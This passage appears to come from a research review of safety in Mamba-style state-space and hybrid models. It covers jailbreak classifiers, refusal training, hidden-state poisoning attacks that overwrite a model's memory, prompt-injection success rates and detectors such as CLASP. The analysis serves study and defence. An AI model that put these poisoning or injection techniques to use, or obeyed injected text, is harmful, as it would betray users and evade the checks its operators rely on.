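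It is less clear what the classifiers detected. Jailbreak prompts often share stock phrases and a recognisable structure, so a classifier can score well by learning the template. Bosco and Srinivasan's first classifier for Falcon-Mamba flagged 78 per cent of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training data as harmless examples reduced the false alarms to zero. At Zamba2's Mamba layers, the classifier still flagged every harmless request in a template after the same change. So although the gate worked well at that site, it lacks a trigger that a service could use.

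In the follow-up *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found detectable differences in eight models, including Mamba. They also blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks by skipping the layers that reacted most strongly, while 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got a normal answer. But they tested this only on a version of Llama-3.1 without its refusal training, and counted broken output as a successful block. It is unknown whether skipping layers would protect Mamba.

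Mamba 2.8B has had no refusal training, so these signals can't depend on the model having learned to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan found the same with five base Mamba models of different sizes. They also detected harm perfectly in Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code that rarely refuses anything, but steering could not make it refuse while keeping its text coherent. A monitor can therefore work on a state-space model with weak refusals, but steering only works if the model already has some tendency to refuse.

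Developers of a new state-space model could also reuse a detector from a transformer when they have few labelled examples. With 64 labelled prompts and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a direction transferred from Llama-3.1 caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8 per cent for a direction computed from the same 64 prompts in Falcon-Mamba alone. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones, so the transferred direction mainly helps with kinds of harm that the labelled examples don't cover.

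### Safety training in NVIDIA's hybrids

Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 are mostly research models, but companies also build hybrids for everyday use. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, combine Mamba layers with attention. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the supervised training data included about 2,000 safety examples, alongside 1.5 million conversations and 2 million science examples. The safety prompts were a mixture of harmful and harmless requests from four existing collections, and guard models checked that the answers were safe. The safety examples were a tiny share of the total, but Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful requests to substantially change how Llama-2 refused.

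Later models had more detailed guidance. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a policy for what kind of answer a sensitive request should get. The model may offer supportive resources such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer only the harmless part of the request. A classifier then removes unsafe answers from the training data. The policy gives the model more options than the stock refusals that Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2 and Gemma, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model can recover after a harmful opening.

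*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds training against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns to the model. NVIDIA trained an "agentic safety teacher" for this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports using largely the same safety examples as Ultra, with additions on demographic bias and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics that have both harmless and harmful uses. In the last main stage of its training, Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from teachers for tool use, reasoning, chat preferences and vision, but had no separate teacher for safety.

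None of these methods depends on how a model stores its context, so developers could use all of them on a transformer. NVIDIA's approach is consistent with the view that ordinary refusal training carries over to hybrids. But we can't tell from a description of the training data how well the training worked. That would require comparing a hybrid and a transformer trained on the same safety examples.

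Training a tool-using hybrid to resist injected instructions also addresses only part of the risk. The model can learn not to obey hostile text, but its Mamba layers still have to process that text, which may push earlier information out of their fixed-size state.

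## When a state-space model's memory is overwritten

A few tokens of hostile text can be enough to push earlier information out of a state-space model's memory, because the model computes from each token how much of its old state to keep. Researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness hidden-state poisoning. The attacker only has to get the model to read the hostile text, for example in a web page, a résumé or a scientific paper.

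### How one token can erase the past

A state made of a single number shows the mechanism:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

Here aₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that is kept, and bₜxₜ is what the current token adds. Suppose one version of a document sets a Monday deadline and another sets a Friday deadline. The state is 8 after "Monday" and 4 after "Friday", and both versions then continue with the same three tokens.

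| Token | aₜ | bₜxₜ | State, Monday version | State, Friday version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary word | 0.95 | 0.5 | 8.10 | 4.30 | 3.80 |
| Overwriting token | 0.02 | 3 | 3.16 | 3.09 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary word | 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 0.07 |

After the overwriting token, the two states are almost the same, so they hold little information about which deadline was in the input. Later tokens can't restore the difference, because each one adds the same amount to both states and multiplies the existing difference by aₜ, which is less than 1.

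In a transformer, distracting text can draw attention away from the deadline, but the deadline remains stored, and the model can attend to it again when answering a later question.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, extend the argument to a full Mamba state. If each inserted token leaves at most a share ρ of the old state, L of them leave at most ρᴸ. Let ‖h‖ be the size of the old state and m the size of what the last token adds. The addition outweighs what is left of the old state once

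L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

If each token halves the old state, and the old state starts ten times as large as the addition, the formula gives 3.3, so four tokens are enough for the addition to outweigh it. But a later layer may still read the small remainder of the old information. In Mamba-2, a single small decay factor clears a whole group of state values, but the attacker has to clear many groups at once.

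### Testing Mamba's memory

Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench25 to measure the forgetting. It has 120 abstracts from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, chosen because they were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Each abstract has two true-or-false questions that a reader can answer from the text alone. Each prompt contains one abstract, followed by a short inserted phrase, up to six unrelated abstracts, and a question about the first abstract. The researchers wrote seven phrases, none of which requires access to the model's weights.

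The researchers compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. Neither model is instruction-tuned. They also tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters in which seven-eighths of the layers are Mamba layers. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages below cover four versions of the prompt and leave out one phrase that their software scored wrongly.

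| Model | Architecture | No phrase | Average with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Mamba's score fell by half, but it was low to begin with. Its accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 55.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Pythia is a poor control because it could hardly answer the questions even without an inserted phrase, so its score had little room to fall. Pythia matches Mamba in size and training data, which is a strength of the design, but the comparison needs a transformer that can do the task.

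Jamba's result fits the theory better, since its attention layers can still access the first abstract. Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, also held up, scoring 0.89 without a phrase and between 0.90 and 1.00 with the same six phrases. But both hybrids are instruction-tuned and much larger than Mamba-2.8b, so attention may not be the only reason they held up.

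Some phrases lowered Mamba-2's already low score of 0.12, and others raised it. The researchers then had another language model propose new phrases and learn from the scores. Of the 95 phrases it tried, 37 lowered Mamba-2's score to the level of guessing.

### When the scoring software was at fault

One of the seven phrases had little effect on Mamba's accuracy, but a scoring error at first made it appear to destroy the model's memory completely. The software found each answer by cutting off as many characters as the prompt contained, but decoding this phrase shifted the count by one. The software therefore cut the first letter from all 960 of Mamba's answers under that phrase, and marked "rue" and "alse" as wrong. Once Le Mercier and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy was 59.7 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent without any phrase.

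The same letter was missing from the answers of transformers that none of the phrases otherwise affected. A harmless phrase with the same punctuation also caused the letter to go missing.

The error also distorted an automated search for phrases that harm Mamba. Because the search selected phrases that produced low scores, it repeatedly chose punctuation that triggered the error. The researchers excluded 38 of its 146 phrases for this reason. The most effective of the other 108 lowered accuracy from 59.2 to 51.7 per cent, and a version with the opposite meaning still lowered it by 5.4 points. The format of the inserted text therefore seems to matter more than the instruction it contains.

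Another result needs the same check. With access to the weights, the researchers optimised a string containing an end-of-document marker, and it appeared to reduce the scores of Mamba, Pythia and Jamba to zero. Pythia has no recurrent state to overwrite, so they attributed the zeros to a broader kind of failure. But in their appendix, they now flag Mamba's zero for the marker alone as a scoring fault. Jamba's zero could have the same cause, which would remove the main evidence that the attack makes a hybrid model forget.

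### Which layers react

Le Mercier and colleagues describe two stages inside Mamba-2.8b. The inserted text first fills the first layer's state, and then the outputs of layers 28 to 37 (of 64) become unusually large. Strings optimised to overwrite only the first layer's state mostly did less damage than the handwritten phrases, so overwriting that state isn't enough by itself.

The reported correlation between the size of layer 29's output and the benchmark score is −0.97. That figure appears to include the false zero, because the published scores reproduce it only with that zero. The mis-scored phrase produced the largest output of all but hardly affected accuracy. Replacing its zero with a score based on the corrected accuracy weakens the correlation to about −0.5. Leaving the phrase out gives −0.94, but from only seven data points. A monitor for large outputs might therefore catch unusual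 text without showing whether the model had forgotten anything.

### The effect on prompt injection

A poisoning phrase contains no task, but an attacker can put the phrase in front of an injected instruction. Le Mercier and colleagues tested this on three everyday tasks, including spotting spam. The figures are attack success values, as percentages.

| Model | Injected instruction alone | With one type of added text | With all types combined |
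|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 49.0 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 38.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 |

The researchers take the last column as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models, because the combined text helped the attack most on Jamba and hindered it on the larger Llama. The middle column makes this less convincing, because that type of added text multiplied the success value by about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, a pure transformer.

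Jamba also recalled the abstracts almost perfectly in the other test. If similar phrases don't make it forget, forgetting probably doesn't explain why it follows injected instructions more often. The added text may make the injected instruction look more legitimate, and Jamba may have had less training than the Llama models to resist that.

### CLASP, a detector for poisoned documents

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) proposes scanning documents before a hybrid or state-space model reads them. A separate copy of Mamba-2.8b reads the document, and the software records the outputs of 26 of its layers at every token. It turns these into 409 numbers, later reduced to the 200 most useful. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, then scores each token without using its neighbours' scores. The software flags the document if any token scores above a threshold.

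The CLASP tests used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with attack phrases, and one with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places. The table gives the results for whole documents as percentages.

| Attack phrases in the test | F1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| All seen in training | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| One phrase left out of training (average) | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| First group of similar phrases left out | 94.3 | 93.5 |
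| Second group left out | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Third group left out | 82.2 | 82.6 |

The third group mixed special control markers with phrases about redaction and safety. CLASP missed about one in six résumés containing them and, judging by its other figures, wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of harmless ones. One résumé in three was malicious in this test. If one in a hundred were malicious in real use, only about 8 per cent of the flagged résumés would contain an attack. These results may overstate CLASP's accuracy, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test data.

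The scoring fault casts doubt on what CLASP detects. Its training data label the mis-scored phrase as an attack, although that phrase barely affected Mamba's memory. The phrase that later turned out to lower Mamba's score by 5.4 points is labelled harmless. CLASP has therefore learned, at least partly, to recognise suspicious wording rather than memory loss. It could still be useful for screening documents, but it might miss an attack that erases memory with innocent-looking text.

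Le Mercier and colleagues did not test CLASP against attackers who knew about it, or on documents other than résumés. They measured only detection, not whether filtering makes a hybrid's answers more reliable. Because common false alarms include semicolons and the word "I", they recommend that a person review every flagged résumé.

*SpectralGuard* (2026) proposes another detector. It argues that monitoring only a model's outputs cannot detect some attacks of this kind, because the answers can stay plausible while the memory collapses. If this is right, a detector has to examine the recurrence itself to catch them.

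### Parmar's measured and predicted threats

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) gives the broadest list of possible attacks, with 14 techniques. Most have no experimental support yet. The experiments used small models of at most 6 million parameters, based on S4, a forerunner of Mamba.

| Threat | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the state through chosen inputs | Changing 50 of 200 positions in synthetic DNA | State disturbed at 51.9% of steps, against 8.6% for random changes |
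| Changing the output through small input changes | Changes guided by the model's gradients | 11 to 156 times the effect of random changes |
| Copying a model through its public interface | Algebra and synthetic matrices | About N² queries instead of N³, for a state of size N |
| Flooding the memory with varied text | Small S4-type model | No effect |
| Manipulating how much state survives | Small S4-type model | No difference from random changes |
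| A planted trigger that acts thousands of tokens later | None completed | Predictions only |

The first two results show that carefully chosen changes do more damage than random ones, which is true of most neural networks. Neither test included a transformer, so they don't show that state-space models are easier to attack than transformers. The two null results are weak evidence about Mamba, because the test models lacked the input-dependent step size that both attacks would exploit.

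Some of the paper's figures are easy to mistake for measurements. Parmar predicts that flooding would make Mamba forget a planted fact 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.4 per cent for a transformer, but no experiment produced either number. In the conclusion, Parmar also describes all three main types of attack as empirically validated, even though the tables for pretrained Mamba and Jamba models are still marked as pending.

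Parmar recommends that a service that keeps a model's state between requests should store it separately for each user and reset it between sessions. This recommendation is sensible without further evidence, because text from one user could otherwise influence another user's answers.

### Whether forgetting removes refusals

A model's safety behaviour can come from its context or its weights. For example, a bank might tell its assistant at the start of every conversation not to discuss other customers' accounts. A pure state-space model has to carry that rule in its state, where later text can overwrite it. Refusal training instead changes the weights, which stay the same whatever the model reads. If a dangerous request arrives after the overwriting text, the model still processes it with what it learned about refusing.

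Forgetting could still weaken trained refusals in some cases. If a user reveals a harmful purpose early in a conversation and later asks a question that would otherwise be harmless, a model that has forgotten the purpose would have no reason to refuse. The overwritten state might also be unlike any that occurred during refusal training. RWKV-6 is sensitive to random changes in its activations, which suggests that disturbing the state could affect refusals even when the disturbance has little to do with harm.

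The two papers by Le Mercier and colleagues don't measure refusal after such an attack, and neither does Parmar's. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b have had no refusal training, so the main comparison couldn't have measured it. The prompt-injection test used models that do refuse, but it measured whether they switched to the attacker's task, and the tasks were harmless.

The benchmark results suggest a way to protect rules held in the context. Mamba's average score under the six valid phrases was 0.08 without a reminder and 0.15 when the prompt ended by reminding the model which abstract mattered. A reminder can't bring back text the state has lost, but a developer could repeat the safety rule after any untrusted document, which would put the full rule back into the state.

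Researchers could test both rules given in the prompt and refusals learned in training in one experiment with Falcon-Mamba, a pure state-space model that does refuse harmful requests. Each prompt would begin with a rule the model would not otherwise follow, continue with either text that overwrites the model's state or ordinary text of the same length, and end with either a request that tests the rule or a plain harmful request. If the overwriting text made the model break the rule but did not change how often it refused harmful requests, only information from the prompt would have been lost. If the model also refused less often, repeating the rules would not be enough, and refusal training would need to include examples with overwritten states.
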